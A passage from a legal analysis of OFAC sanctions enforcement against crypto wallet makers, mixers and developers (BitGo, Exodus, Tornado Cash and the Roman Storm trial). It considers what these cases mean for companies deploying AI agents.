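Each of the seven companies could have refused the transactions. ShapeShift was the other party to every trade on its platform, and BitPay received the buyer's crypto and converted it before paying the merchant. Binance held its users' funds and kept the ledger that recorded their trades. Each company also had enough information to stop many of the transactions with a reasonably careful check.

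Strict liability requires neither control nor information, and collecting less data would be a poor defence, since OFAC expects companies to find out whom they serve. But OFAC relied on both when it explained why these companies were at fault, and both are likely to affect how it treats a company that uses AI agents.

A business that lets an agent make payments usually has control, because it can set rules in the signing layer. It is less clear what information the business has. Before paying for the shop's product photographs, an agent might read the seller's whole website, including a contact page with an address in Sevastopol, Crimea. No employee would have seen that page. But OFAC told crypto companies to use location data they had collected for other purposes, and by the same reasoning it could treat the address as information the shop had and ignored.

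## When is a wallet maker liable if it never holds the money?

The maker of a non-custodial wallet cannot refuse a forbidden payment as an exchange can, and it may never learn that the payment happened. Developers who publish agent software for other people to run are in a similar position, so OFAC's settlements with the wallet companies BitGo and Exodus are the closest comparison for them.

### BitGo ran the service

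BitGo, of Palo Alto, California, offered a "hot wallet", which keeps its keys online. Customers opened an account, logged in to BitGo's platform and sent crypto from there. OFAC (2020) described the service as non-custodial but said BitGo had "processed" 183 transactions, totaling $9,127.79, for people in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria.

BitGo recorded these customers' IP addresses when they logged in. Until April 2018 it asked individuals only for a name and an email address. After that it asked for their country but generally did not verify the answer. The starting penalty was $1,000 per transaction, or $183,000 in total. BitGo paid $98,830, nearly eleven times what these customers had sent.

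The label "non-custodial" therefore did not protect BitGo. The company operated the platform its customers logged in to and could have turned some of them away, as it did once it started blocking IP addresses. A company whose program runs on the user's own computer has less control.

### Exodus answered its users

Exodus, a company in Omaha, Nebraska, has given away its wallet software since July 2016. Users download the program and use it to create and store their keys. Exodus made its money by contracting with outside firms so that users could trade from inside the wallet, and collecting a fee on each trade.

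Exodus's terms of use, which every user had to accept, barred anyone from taking the software into a country under US embargo. For much of the period that OFAC examined, Exodus had no other practical means of keeping the wallet out of Iran. It also had not adequately told its staff about the ban.

The relevant staff answered technical questions by email. Most were independent contractors around the world who reported to managers in the United States. Between 17 October 2017 and 4 January 2019, they helped users who said they were in Iran on 254 occasions, or about four times a week. This generally let the users keep using the wallet or the exchanges connected to it. Several users had explicitly asked whether US sanctions might affect their use of the wallet, and staff helped them anyway.

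Exodus's support staff routinely recommended VPNs to customers everywhere, for privacy and security. In the spring of 2018, one of its partner exchanges began blocking IP addresses in Iran, so the same advice could now help users there get around the block. Those users wrote in to ask why their trades no longer worked. On 16 May, Exodus's chief executive replied to an inquiry about them that the exchange was probably blocking them to comply with US sanctions, and managers and support staff came to share that understanding.

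On 12 occasions, staff told a user in Iran that exchanges were blocking Iranians because of US sanctions or US law, but still recommended a VPN. On 24 May, one staff member explained that the wallet just forwards the user's current IP address to the exchange, so the exchange would probably not notice an Iranian user who had changed it.

OFAC called these 12 answers willful and reckless. The recklessness is easy to see, but willfulness is more debatable because it requires knowing that one's own act is illegal. The staff clearly knew that the law restricted the exchange, but they may not have known that it also restricted Exodus. OFAC recorded in the settlement agreement that they "did not fully recognize how U.S. sanctions applied" to the company's services. A contractor who thought sanctions applied only to the exchange would have been careless, perhaps badly so, without deciding to break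 the law.

OFAC had a good reply available. The Iran regulations separately forbid any transaction that evades the sanctions, and helping someone get past a block that you know exists because of sanctions looks a lot like evasion. OFAC listed evasion, attempt and causing a violation together for the 12 answers, without choosing among them.

No court will test any of this because Exodus settled. It admitted nothing and promised not to publicly contradict the agreement's account of the facts.

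### What the answers cost

OFAC priced the answers in two groups, using the penalty table in its guidelines.

| | Answers | Starting penalty each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 12 | $377,700 | $4,532,400 |
| Non-egregious | 242 | $1,000 | $242,000 |
| All | 254 | | $4,774,400 |

OFAC then took off 35 percent, for a settlement of $3,103,360. Exodus had to pay $2,473,360 of this within 15 days. OFAC suspended the remaining $630,000 on condition that the company spend that much on sanctions compliance within two years.

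OFAC did not explain how it valued an email, but $1,000 is the lowest amount on its schedule, which suggests that it valued the help itself and not the trades the help made possible.

The 12 emails that OFAC treated as egregious violations account for 95 percent of the starting penalty. If OFAC had treated all 254 violations as ordinary, the same discount would have left Exodus owing $165,100. If it had treated them all as egregious, the starting penalty would have been about $95.9 million. That outcome was plausible, because OFAC found that Exodus had shown reckless disregard in all 254 cases. OFAC did not say why it treated only 12 as egregious. The most likely reason is that in those 12 exchanges Exodus staff had written down both the legal restriction and the way around it.

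No proof of fault was needed for the ordinary answers, because strict liability attaches to the service. So the same 242 emails from an AI support agent could presumably have cost the company just as much.

Exodus paid 65 percent of its starting penalty, a larger share than any of the exchanges paid. This fits OFAC's pattern of giving the largest discounts when the number of violations is huge. OFAC gave Exodus credit for spending millions of dollars on compliance, its clean record, its small size at the time and its cooperation over several years.

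As part of that cooperation, Exodus agreed to suspend the limitation period. The last of the answers dates from January 2019, so the old five-year limit would otherwise have expired in January 2024, three months before Congress extended it to ten years. If Exodus had refused, OFAC would have had to act much sooner.

Exodus missed out on a larger penalty reduction by not reporting itself to OFAC. The consulting firm K2 Integrity notes that the company could have done so in December 2018, when it took advice from outside lawyers. Self-disclosure would have at least halved the starting penalty.

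### What OFAC left out of the count

Exodus had more contact with Iran than these emails. People there had evidently obtained the wallet, and some had traded through the partner exchanges, which normally earned Exodus a fee. OFAC could have alleged violations over the downloads or the fees, but all 254 violations it alleged were replies to people who had said they were in Iran. OFAC's release mentions downloads only for scale, noting that the violations were a fraction of a percent of the wallet's annual downloads and support inquiries.

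OFAC alleged that the "provision of customer support services" appeared to violate the ban on exporting services to Iran. The law firm DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) wrongly says that OFAC identified the provision of the wallets as a prohibited export.

A developer who posts a program online offers everybody the same file and may not know who downloads it. A support worker deals with one person at a time, and in these cases the person had said where he was. If liability depends on direct contact like the support worker's, developers can control their exposure to it.

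But OFAC did not say that the downloads were lawful. It may have lacked records of where people downloaded the wallet, or thought the emails were enough to secure a settlement. It also criticised Exodus for having no meaningful mechanism "to prevent the use of Exodus Wallet in sanctioned jurisdictions", which suggests that it saw something wrong with that use.

The text of the ban does not distinguish publishing software from providing a service either. The eCFR's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012) bar US persons from supplying "any goods, technology, or services" to Iran, directly or indirectly, and treat software as a kind of good. Offering a wallet for free does not help, because Judge Castel (2021) concluded in *United States of America v. Virgil Griffith* that a service includes useful work that nobody pays for. Any legal protection for publishing software would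 have to come from outside the text of the ban.

### The exemption for information

In 1988, after the government had been seizing books and magazines from embargoed countries, Congress added the Berman Amendment to IEEPA. The amendment bars the President from regulating or prohibiting trade in "informational materials" such as publications, films, photographs and tapes, even when the trade is commercial.

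OFAC interpreted the amendment narrowly, excluding intangible things such as telecommunications transmissions. On that basis it stopped the broadcaster ABC from carrying out an $8.7 million deal to televise the 1991 Pan American Games from Havana. In 1994 Congress overrode that exclusion by extending the exemption to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and it added CD-ROMs to the list of examples.

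Congress did not change another of OFAC's limits on the exemption, and that limit remains in force. It excludes material "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, substantive alterations of existing material, and marketing and business consulting.

In the leading case on that limit, Ali Amirnazmi, a chemical engineer with American and Iranian citizenship, sold software called ChemPlan to Iran's state petrochemical company, starting with a $64,000 subscription in 1997. ChemPlan combined a database of chemical processes with a planning tool that calculated production costs. A jury convicted him of sanctions violations, among other crimes, and he argued on appeal that the program was exempt information.

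In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), Judge Scirica accepted that software can qualify. Writing for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, he said the key distinction was between materials "widely circulated in a standardized format" and those that are "bespoke". Amirnazmi's program, ChemPlan, did not qualify because a technician had testified that each package was tailored to the customer, and because Amirnazmi had offered to adapt the program to the Iranian company's needs. The court upheld his four-year sentence.

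This distinction fits the Exodus case well, although OFAC did not mention the exemption there. People who download a free wallet generally receive the same finished program, while support staff write each email after a user asks for help and tailor it to that user's problem. By the same reasoning, a language model's published weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) are a standardised product, while the answers a hosted model writes for each user look bespoke. No court is known to have applied the test to either weights or answers.

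The Griffith case was close to the line between exempt speech and a sanctions violation. Virgil Griffith, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the main blockchains, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea in 2019. He said he had told the audience only what anyone could find through Google. Prosecutors said he had drawn diagrams on a whiteboard and taken questions. Castel ruled that a jury would have to decide whether the talk was exempt, but none did because Griffith pleaded guilty. He received 63 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Justice Department's *Two European Citizens Charged*.

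### How much published code does it protect?

The exemption is harder to apply to a wallet than to a book. The trial judge in Amirnazmi's case noted that ChemPlan let users enter their own data and generate customised reports. Nearly all software does something similar, and a wallet creates new keys for each user. If that were enough to make a program unfinished, the exemption would protect almost no software. The appeals court relied more on the tailoring, but it also mentioned the program's "dynamism", so it remains unclear whether such features are enough.

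OFAC's regulations add two exclusions. One covers software subject to the Commerce Department's export controls. This is less of a problem for open-source developers, because those controls generally do not apply to software freely available to the public. TURBOFAC's *OFAC Russia FAQ 503*, a note in a research database on sanctions law, points out that software outside the export controls can still qualify for the exemption if it meets the usual conditions.

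The other exclusion is a bigger problem for wallet developers. It covers exports of software "for use in the transmission of any data", and wallets are made to send signed transactions to a network. Read literally, it would also cover web browsers. OFAC probably had telecommunications in mind, since the same provision deals with satellite capacity, and Congress put no such exclusion in the statute. But a developer might still have to argue this in court.

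OFAC's licensing practice also suggests that it does not regard software exports as generally exempt. Its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024), issued that May, gives standing permission to supply Iran with certain software, services and hardware for communicating over the internet. Nobody would need this permission if all such software were already exempt. The permission covers much more than published code, which limits the argument, but it is hard to believe that OFAC would require permission for a chat program and none for a wallet.

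Clear guidance is scarce. *OFAC MUL 367* says the letter it describes is the only item in TURBOFAC's collection in which OFAC directly addresses US software known to be "published" for export-control purposes.

Courts have given developers little reassurance. Roman Storm, a developer of the mixer Tornado Cash, was charged with conspiring to evade sanctions. According to DLA Piper (2024), he argued that the mixer's smart contracts and user interface were informational materials. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case in 2024, saying she could not simply accept that the government was prosecuting Storm "merely for writing code", according to Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder*.

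Coin Center, a crypto policy group that had filed a brief supporting Storm, criticised the judge's reasoning in *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss*. On sanctions, it mainly argues that she should have applied the broader words of the statute instead of OFAC's narrow regulation. It also argues that courts no longer owe OFAC any deference. This second argument is serious because Scirica upheld OFAC's limit under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024.

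But the Supreme Court also said it was not reopening past decisions that relied on *Chevron*. Scirica also reasoned that Congress knew about OFAC's limit in 1994 and chose to leave it in place. A court looking at the question afresh could easily agree with him.

The First Amendment may protect some activities that the exemption does not cover. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled for a plaintiff who challenged sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court. According to Mondaq's *The International Criminal Court, US Sanctions and the First Amendment*, the judge found that the sanctions order unconstitutionally restricted the plaintiff's speech-based activities because of their content.

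The U.S. government has also relied on the exemption. In *Government's Reply In Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025), it answered a similar challenge by arguing that the exemption, existing agency guidance and recent Supreme Court decisions limit what the ban on "services" covers, and that the plaintiffs had not shown that the sanctions would restrict them at all. It filed the brief 15 days after OFAC announced the Exodus settlement. Developers can quote the brief, although an argument about advocacy for a court may not carry over to advice about VPNs.

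### Are all wallet makers on notice?

The open-source industry had settled on a version of the distinction between publishing code and providing a service before the Exodus case. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025), a guide for programmers, says that OFAC appears to treat existing open-source code as informational material, so developers may accept an unsolicited code change from someone on the SDN list. But discussing the change with its author or helping to improve it could count as a service. The guide advises developers to keep communication one-way and warns that OFAC has issued no clear guidance on open source.

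On this reading, Exodus faced enforcement because its help desk assisted sanctioned users, and a developer who publishes finished code and never corresponds with such users is fairly safe from liability.

K2 Integrity reads the settlement much more broadly. It says the case puts US companies that build crypto infrastructure "on notice that sanctions compliance controls are mandatory", and sees it as a clear precedent for wallet providers, infrastructure companies and front-end developers (who build the websites and apps people use to reach a crypto service). It considers the exemption for information too narrow to rely on without a solid legal opinion.

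K2 sells compliance advice, and some of its claims go too far. OFAC does not generally require a compliance programme, a settlement is not a legal precedent, and the BitGo case had already shown that a non-custodial service could break the rules. K2 also concedes that OFAC avoided the debate over the part wallets play in their users' transactions, which is the question a wallet maker with no help desk most needs answered.

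K2's view is the better guide to what OFAC will want from companies, though. OFAC told digital asset companies to screen for location wherever IP addresses or customers' statements reveal it. Exodus has since installed automated screening and technical measures to prevent dealings with sanctioned crypto addresses, even though it still doesn't hold users' money. Few companies could limit themselves to publishing software anyway. Exodus worked with partner exchanges, collected fees and helped users, and OFAC could call each of these ongoing relationships a service.

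The publishing argument also gives companies a reason to avoid learning about their users. On the Linux Foundation's reasoning, a company that refuses to answer email runs less risk because it knows less about them. OFAC has long resisted rules that reward not knowing, so it would probably scrutinize a company that closed its help desk for this reason and kept collecting fees.

Front-end developers fall between the two cases. A company that hosts a trading website never holds its visitors' crypto, but it can see their IP addresses and block them, much as BitGo could. If a stranger copies the site's code and runs it on another server, the original author can do neither, and the case for treating the code as published information is strongest.

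## Can the government sanction a service or its code?

BitGo and Exodus were American companies, so OFAC could penalise them for dealing with people US sanctions barred them from serving. Many services that move money for hackers are foreign and have no duty to obey US sanctions, so OFAC designates them instead.

Sanctioning a service works when someone runs it and owns assets that others can freeze. In August 2022, OFAC designated Tornado Cash, a mixer whose main programs nobody could change or switch off. A federal appeals court later ruled that OFAC had no power to block those programs.

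### Mixers and exchanges

OFAC first sanctioned a mixer, Blender, in May 2022. According to OFAC, Blender had processed more than $20.5 million for the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking team that had stolen about $620 million from the online game Axie Infinity that spring. In November 2023 OFAC sanctioned Sinbad, another mixer that Lazarus used, while the FBI and European police seized Sinbad's website.

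In such cases, OFAC usually relies on material support as its legal ground. The executive orders behind many sanctions programmes let it designate anyone who has materially assisted a listed party or a forbidden activity, or supplied either with goods or services. Their wording does not require that the supporter knew whom it was helping.

Other orders let OFAC designate a company for the business it is in. In April 2022 OFAC listed Garantex, an exchange that operated mostly from Moscow, for working in Russia's financial services sector. OFAC had linked more than $100 million of Garantex's transactions to criminals and darknet markets, but the designation did not legally depend on those links. Police seized Garantex's website in March 2025, and its staff set up a successor, Grinex, which OFAC designated that August.

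OFAC used both grounds against Iranian exchanges in 2026. On 2 June it designated Nobitex, which had processed more than half of Iran's incoming crypto the year before, along with Wallex, Bitpin and Ramzinex. According to U.S. Treasury's *Economic Fury Targets Iran’s Largest Digital Asset Exchange for Terror Finance*, OFAC designated Nobitex for supporting the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and for operating in Iran's financial sector. It designated the other three only for operating in that sector. OFAC also listed several of Nobitex's leaders, including the co-founder who led its blockchain work.

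US persons already had to avoid these exchanges, because OFAC had explained a month earlier that Iranian crypto exchanges count as Iranian financial institutions, whose property US persons must block. The listings mattered more to foreign firms, which OFAC warned could face sanctions themselves for dealing with the exchanges. That August, OFAC designated Siavash Kayvanpour, who ran an exchange called Shelbit through companies in Georgia, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Crypto Exchanges Funding Iran’s IRGC and Enabling Illicit Finance*, crypto addresses under his control had sent more than $2 million to Nobitex.

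On 24 August, OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(i) of Executive Order 13902* (2026) extended the sector ground for sanctions to Iran's digital asset, technology, gold, aviation and shipping sectors. According to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, this allows OFAC to add any person who operates in one of these sectors, wherever they are, to its sanctions list, but did not put every Iranian crypto company on it. OFAC has also designated BitBank, a crypto venture that the listed financier Babak Zanjani controls, according to U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Digital Asset Exchange Enabling the Iranian Regime*.

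An Iranian firm that builds AI agents would presumably belong to the technology sector. If so, OFAC could designate it for its line of business, regardless of what its agents had done.

### A host listed over its users

Two days after the Iran determination, OFAC designated Autistici Inventati, an Italian collective that has run internet services for activists since 2001. OFAC's *Counter Terrorism Designations; Issuance of Counter Terrorism General License* (2026) lists its organisation type as data processing and hosting. The collective's services include encrypted email, chat, video calls, website hosting and a blogging platform called Noblogs.

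The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* bases its case against the collective on who used its services, including the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a militant group that the United States, Britain and the European Union have all designated. Treasury did not allege that the collective had attacked anyone. The formal ground was support for "an act of terrorism", but Treasury named no attack that the collective's email accounts or websites had helped.

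Treasury stressed that the collective vets its users and serves only people it believes share its politics. For most online services, vetting users is a safeguard, but here it suggested that the provider knew whom it was helping. A company that offered an AI agent to a hand-picked group of customers would be in a similar position. One that let anyone sign up could at least say it had not chosen its users. But neither vetting nor knowledge appears in the legal ground, and OFAC could use it against an open service as well.

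The designation is contentious. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many security experts consider the administration's focus on far-left terrorism disproportionate. *The Server Called Paranoia*, a defence of the collective, argues that the United States is trying to make it "economically and technologically untouchable". That is a fair description of a listing's effect on a provider, which loses its American suppliers as well as its American users. OFAC gave people until 25 September to wind down their dealings, according to JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026).

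A listed provider can ask OFAC to remove it or sue in an American court. These suits are hard to win because judges generally uphold a designation that rests on substantial evidence and is not arbitrary. OFAC can also block American organisations. In 2001 it blocked the Holy Land Foundation, a charity in Texas, over its support for Hamas, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2003. But such cases are rare, and an American AI developer is much more likely to face a penalty than a listing.

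### How Tornado Cash worked

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run when someone sends them a transaction. Its developers, including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, put it on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. The Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) describes how it works. Suppose a user wants to move 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, to a new address without anyone linking that address to her old one.

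1. She sends the 100 ether to a "pool" contract that accepts only deposits of that size, and receives a secret password.
2. She waits while other people put 100 ether into the same pool.
3. She uses the password to withdraw 100 ether to her new address.

Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals on the public ledger, but not which deposit belongs to which withdrawal. The link would be obvious if the pool had only one user, but with thousands of users it is very hard to find.

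Withdrawing requires a network fee, and sending money to the new address to cover it could link that address to her. The developers therefore added relayers, independent operators who pay the fee and take a cut of the withdrawal without holding the user's money. The developers also created a token called TORN. People who locked up their tokens could vote in a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body that makes decisions through votes recorded on the blockchain, and could receive a share of the relayers' fees.

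At first the developers could change the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, and gave up that power for good. By 2022, Tornado Cash was a mixture of parts that people controlled and parts that nobody did:

| Part | What it did | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Took deposits and paid withdrawals | Nobody |
| Relayer registry | Listed relayers and collected fees from most of them | Token holders, by vote |
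| Relayers | Paid network fees for users | Each relayer's operator |
| Website | Helped people use the pools | Whoever ran it |

The pools worked without the other parts, so a user with enough technical skill could skip the website and the relayers and deal with a pool directly.

### The designation and OFAC's answers on code

On 8 August 2022, OFAC designated the Tornado Cash website, a donation address and 37 smart contracts, at least 20 of which were immutable. In *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*, Levin, McDonald and colleagues recount OFAC's allegation that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion, including more than $455 million that Lazarus had stolen. The larger figure is hard to believe, because the Fifth Circuit later noted that nearly a quarter of the money sent to mixers in 2022 had ties to laundering, which means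 most of it did not.

OFAC claimed that Lazarus had used the software, but not that North Korea owned or controlled it. In November OFAC replaced the designation with one that covered 53 Ethereum addresses and described Tornado Cash as an entity organised under its DAO.

The ban covered every American user, whatever their reasons. Tyler Almeida had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort without drawing the attention of Russian hackers. Kevin Vitale had used it after someone linked his crypto to his home address. Anyone with money still in a pool needed a licence from OFAC to take it out.

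It was also unclear whether Americans could still publish the source code. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had removed the project. In September 2022 OFAC said that US persons could copy the code, post it online, discuss it, teach it and print it in textbooks, as long as they didn't use it for a forbidden transaction. They could also visit the project's website. OFAC was letting people read the code but not use the running program. The Exodus and Amirnazmi cases draw a similar distinction between published information and a service.

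OFAC also addressed people who had never chosen to use the mixer. After the designation, someone sent small amounts through Tornado Cash to the public addresses of celebrities, who had no way to refuse them. OFAC said that its rules technically applied to the recipients, but that it would not prioritise enforcement against those who reported the money late. This was sensible, but it left the celebrities dependent on OFAC's restraint.

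### Two lawsuits

Almeida, Vitale and four other users sued in Texas in 2022, with funding from Coinbase, a large American exchange. The policy group Coin Center brought a similar case in Florida. The plaintiffs in both cases lost in district court in 2023.

IEEPA lets the government block property only if a foreigner has an interest in it, so the government had to show that a foreign person or organisation was behind Tornado Cash, that the contracts were property, and that the organisation had an interest in them. The users disputed all three. Their main argument, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024), was that the immutable contracts were not property.

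The Texas district court accepted the government's position on every point. It held that Tornado Cash was an association of its founders, developers and DAO, so OFAC could designate it as it would a company. It treated the smart contracts as a kind of standing offer that users accept by depositing money, and compared them to vending machines, which also carry out a bargain with no person present. It found that the DAO had an interest in the contracts because they brought it revenue. BCLP, another law firm, notes that the court gave "heightened deference" to OFAC's definition of property.

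### What the appeals court decided

The users appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The court ruled on 26 November 2024. The Supreme Court had abandoned the *Chevron* doctrine by then, so Judge Don Willett wrote that the court had to find the best reading of the statute for itself. He considered only whether the immutable contracts were property, because the designation could not stand if they weren't.

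IEEPA doesn't define property. Willett consulted dictionaries from around 1977, when Congress passed the Act, and found that property is something a person can own. An owner can typically use a thing, dispose of it and, most importantly, keep other people away from it. After the 2020 ceremony, no one could alter or remove the pools, or stop anyone with an internet connection, including Lazarus, from using them. The pools were therefore not property in the ordinary meaning of the word.

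The government relied on OFAC's own definition, which lists "contracts of any nature whatsoever" and "services of any nature whatsoever". Willett replied that everything on the list, from bank deposits to patents, is something people can own, so the definition doesn't remove the need for ownership. He then held that the pools would not qualify as contracts or services anyway. As Levin and colleagues explain, the court reasoned that a contract requires at least two parties, and a pool has no second party to agree to anything. It also reasoned that a service requires human effort, whereas the pools are only code that someone might use as a tool in performing a service.

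The government also argued that owners do not always have complete control, and that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as an inventor profits from a patent. Willett agreed that control need not be complete but said that ownership requires some. He said the profit argument confused an interest in property with property itself. The fees went through the relayer registry, which people could change, not through the pools, and the government had produced no evidence that any foreigner had locked up tokens to earn them. Unlike the pools, a patent also has an owner who can stop others from using the invention.

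The government's best comparison, to a vending machine, weakens its case. A vending machine has an owner who stocks it and can unplug it, and a customer who loses a dollar can complain to that owner. It is hard to see whom a depositor could have sued for breach of contract if a pool had failed to return a deposit.

Willett was less convincing when he pointed out that the sanctions had not stopped Lazarus from withdrawing its money. Putting a Russian bank on the SDN list doesn't stop it from operating in Russia either, and OFAC could likewise forbid Americans to use the pools even if it couldn't close them. But IEEPA ties this kind of ban to property, and the pools had no owner, so they weren't anyone's property. Willett called OFAC's concern about laundering legitimate and left it to Congress to update the law.

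An AI company would probably fail if it argued that an agent's work lacks the human effort required for a service. A company that hosts an agent for customers maintains the system, charges for it and can turn it off, so by the court's reasoning it is using a tool to perform a service. Willett was also interpreting "service" as part of a definition of property, and did not decide what counts as exporting a service to an embargoed country.

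### The delisting and the abandoned mixer rule

OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the SDN list in March 2025. Treasury presented this as a use of its discretion and argued that the users' case was now moot. The users objected that OFAC could relist Tornado Cash once the case ended. In April the Texas district court entered final judgment for them, holding the designation unlawful and permanently barring OFAC from enforcing it. Coin Center's appeal of its Florida case to the Eleventh Circuit ended that July at both sides' request, without a ruling.

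The Treasury could also act against mixers without blocking code. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) would have required banks, exchanges and other financial institutions to record and report transactions they suspected of involving foreign mixing. Because the rule would have applied to those institutions, it would not have mattered whether anybody owned the mixer.

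FinCEN never completed its proposed mixer rule. In March 2026, the Treasury told Congress that lawful users may use mixers to protect their financial privacy (Wright, 2026, *US Treasury says lawful crypto users may use mixers for financial privacy*). It also declined to recommend new restrictions on mixers that don't hold their users' money, according to crypto.jobs' *Treasury Report Signals Regulatory Shift on Crypto Mixers, Proposes New AML Framework*. On 5 October 2026, FinCEN withdrew the proposal as part of the administration's "deregulatory agenda" (FinCEN, 2026). It also dropped a 2020 proposal on payments involving non-custodial wallets (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*).

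The court's ruling did not require the withdrawal, and a later administration could propose the rule again. The withdrawal is therefore better evidence of the government's current priorities than of its powers.

### How far the ruling reaches

*Van Loon* is binding precedent only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The final judgment protects the Tornado Cash pools from the 2022 designation, but if OFAC listed another immutable program, a court in New York or California could agree with the Florida and Texas district judges. Those judges ruled before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, so their decisions would carry less weight now. Congress could also settle the question by changing IEEPA.

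Within the Fifth Circuit, the protection covers only programs that nobody controls. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) distinguishes these from contracts that an operator can update or disconnect. Tornado Cash's registry was one such contract, and the developers could have disconnected it to comply with sanctions. The website and the relayers had operators too. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an entity that OFAC could designate, so OFAC might still be able to list a DAO and block any property it owns.

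The ruling also does not make it lawful to send money to a listed person through a pool. The crypto in the pool still belongs to someone, and a US person who pays Lazarus violates sanctions whichever program carries the payment.

The ruling creates an incentive for developers to give up the power to shut their programs down. Doing so makes a program harder to sanction, but the developer can then no longer shut it down to stop a crime. Very few AI agents could become harder to sanction this way, because an agent typically needs a server, a model and an account with a payment service, and somebody controls each of them. The closest parallel is probably a model whose developer has published its weights and cannot recall the copies.

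Even full immutability protected only the program, not its developers. In August 2023, three years after the developers gave up control of the pools, OFAC put Semenov on the SDN list under his own name, and prosecutors charged him and Storm. OFAC kept Semenov on the list when it later removed Tornado Cash.

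## When do developers face criminal charges for what users do?

Prosecutors have a harder job than OFAC because they must prove to a jury, beyond a reasonable doubt, what a developer like Storm knew or intended. They have still won convictions against several people who built or ran crypto tools. Of the convictions described here, only Virgil Griffith's was for breaking sanctions.

### Three charges

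Prosecutors charged Storm with three counts of conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a crime. They had to prove that he had knowingly joined such an agreement, but not that he had moved any criminal's money himself.

| Conspiracy to commit | What the defendant must have known or intended | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions violations | That the conduct was unlawful | 20 years |
| Money laundering | That the money came from crime and the transactions were designed to hide this | 20 years |
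| Unlicensed money transmitting | Depends on the version charged | 5 years |

The last of these is an offence under section 1960 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, and its name is misleading. Raymond and Akbari (2025), in *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness*, explain that a money transmitting business counts as "unlicensed" if any of these is true:

- It lacks a state licence that it needs. The statute says it doesn't matter whether the defendant knew about the requirement.
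- It has not registered with FinCEN.
- It transmits money that the defendant knows came from crime, or that is meant to support crime.

A business that holds every licence can still count as "unlicensed" if its owner knows it is moving stolen money. Prosecutors dropped the registration version of the charge against Storm two months before his trial, so the case that went to the jury was about what he knew, not whether he had registered.

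Section 1960 defines money transmitting as transferring funds for the public "by any and all means". It does not specify whether the person has to hold the money, and most of the legal argument over crypto developers has been about that question.

### The case against Storm

Storm and his co-founders gave up control of Tornado Cash's pools in 2020 but kept running much of the service around the pools. According to prosecutors, as described in the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025), the founders paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) notes that they could profit from owning the project's tokens.

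Prosecutors said Storm knew of many occasions when criminals had sent stolen crypto through the mixer, more than $1 billion in all. Hacking victims had written to the founders asking for help. Jurors also heard that Storm had a T-shirt showing a washing machine with the Tornado Cash logo, which he may have meant as a joke.

The most damaging episode followed the Axie Infinity theft of March 2022. In mid-April the FBI publicly blamed the Lazarus Group, and OFAC listed a crypto address that held some of the stolen money. The founders then added a check to the Tornado Cash website that compared depositors' addresses with OFAC's list. Lazarus could get around it by using a new address or skipping the website. The indictment alleged that the founders publicly announced the check but agreed in private messages that it would not work. Hundreds of millions of dollars from the theft passed through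 the mixer.

The check probably did Storm more harm than good in court. It showed that the founders had noticed the sanctions and could still change the part of the service that many people used. If prosecutors read the private messages correctly, it also showed that the founders cared more about looking compliant than about stopping Lazarus, much as Binance's managers had.

Storm's lawyers presented him as the author of a privacy tool with many lawful users. They argued that he could not have kept Lazarus out of the pools, and that knowing about a crime isn't the same as joining it. The website check also gives the defense some support, since a person who wanted to help North Korea would have had little reason to block its address.

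On 6 August 2025, after a four-week trial, the jury found Storm guilty of the section 1960 conspiracy. The verdict form also listed laundering and sanctions counts (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), but the jurors could not agree on either. Judge Failla declared a mistrial on those two counts, so the government can try them again.

Nobody outside the jury room knows why the jurors split, but one possible explanation is that the charges required different mental states. A juror could be sure that Storm knew stolen money was going through his service and still doubt that he knew it was illegal to keep the website running. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, says in *Rule 29 and Rule 33 Motions* (2025) that prosecutors tried to prove the two undecided charges mostly through circumstantial evidence. That is a fair description but a weak criticism,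 because juries usually have to infer what a defendant knew.

### The fight over the verdict

Storm asked Failla to acquit him on all three counts. A judge can do this only if no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence, and few defendants succeed. On section 1960, Storm argues that he never transmitted anything because users moved their own crypto through pools that nobody controlled. Atlas21's *Tornado Cash* (2025) reports the government's reply that Tornado Cash did transfer users' funds.

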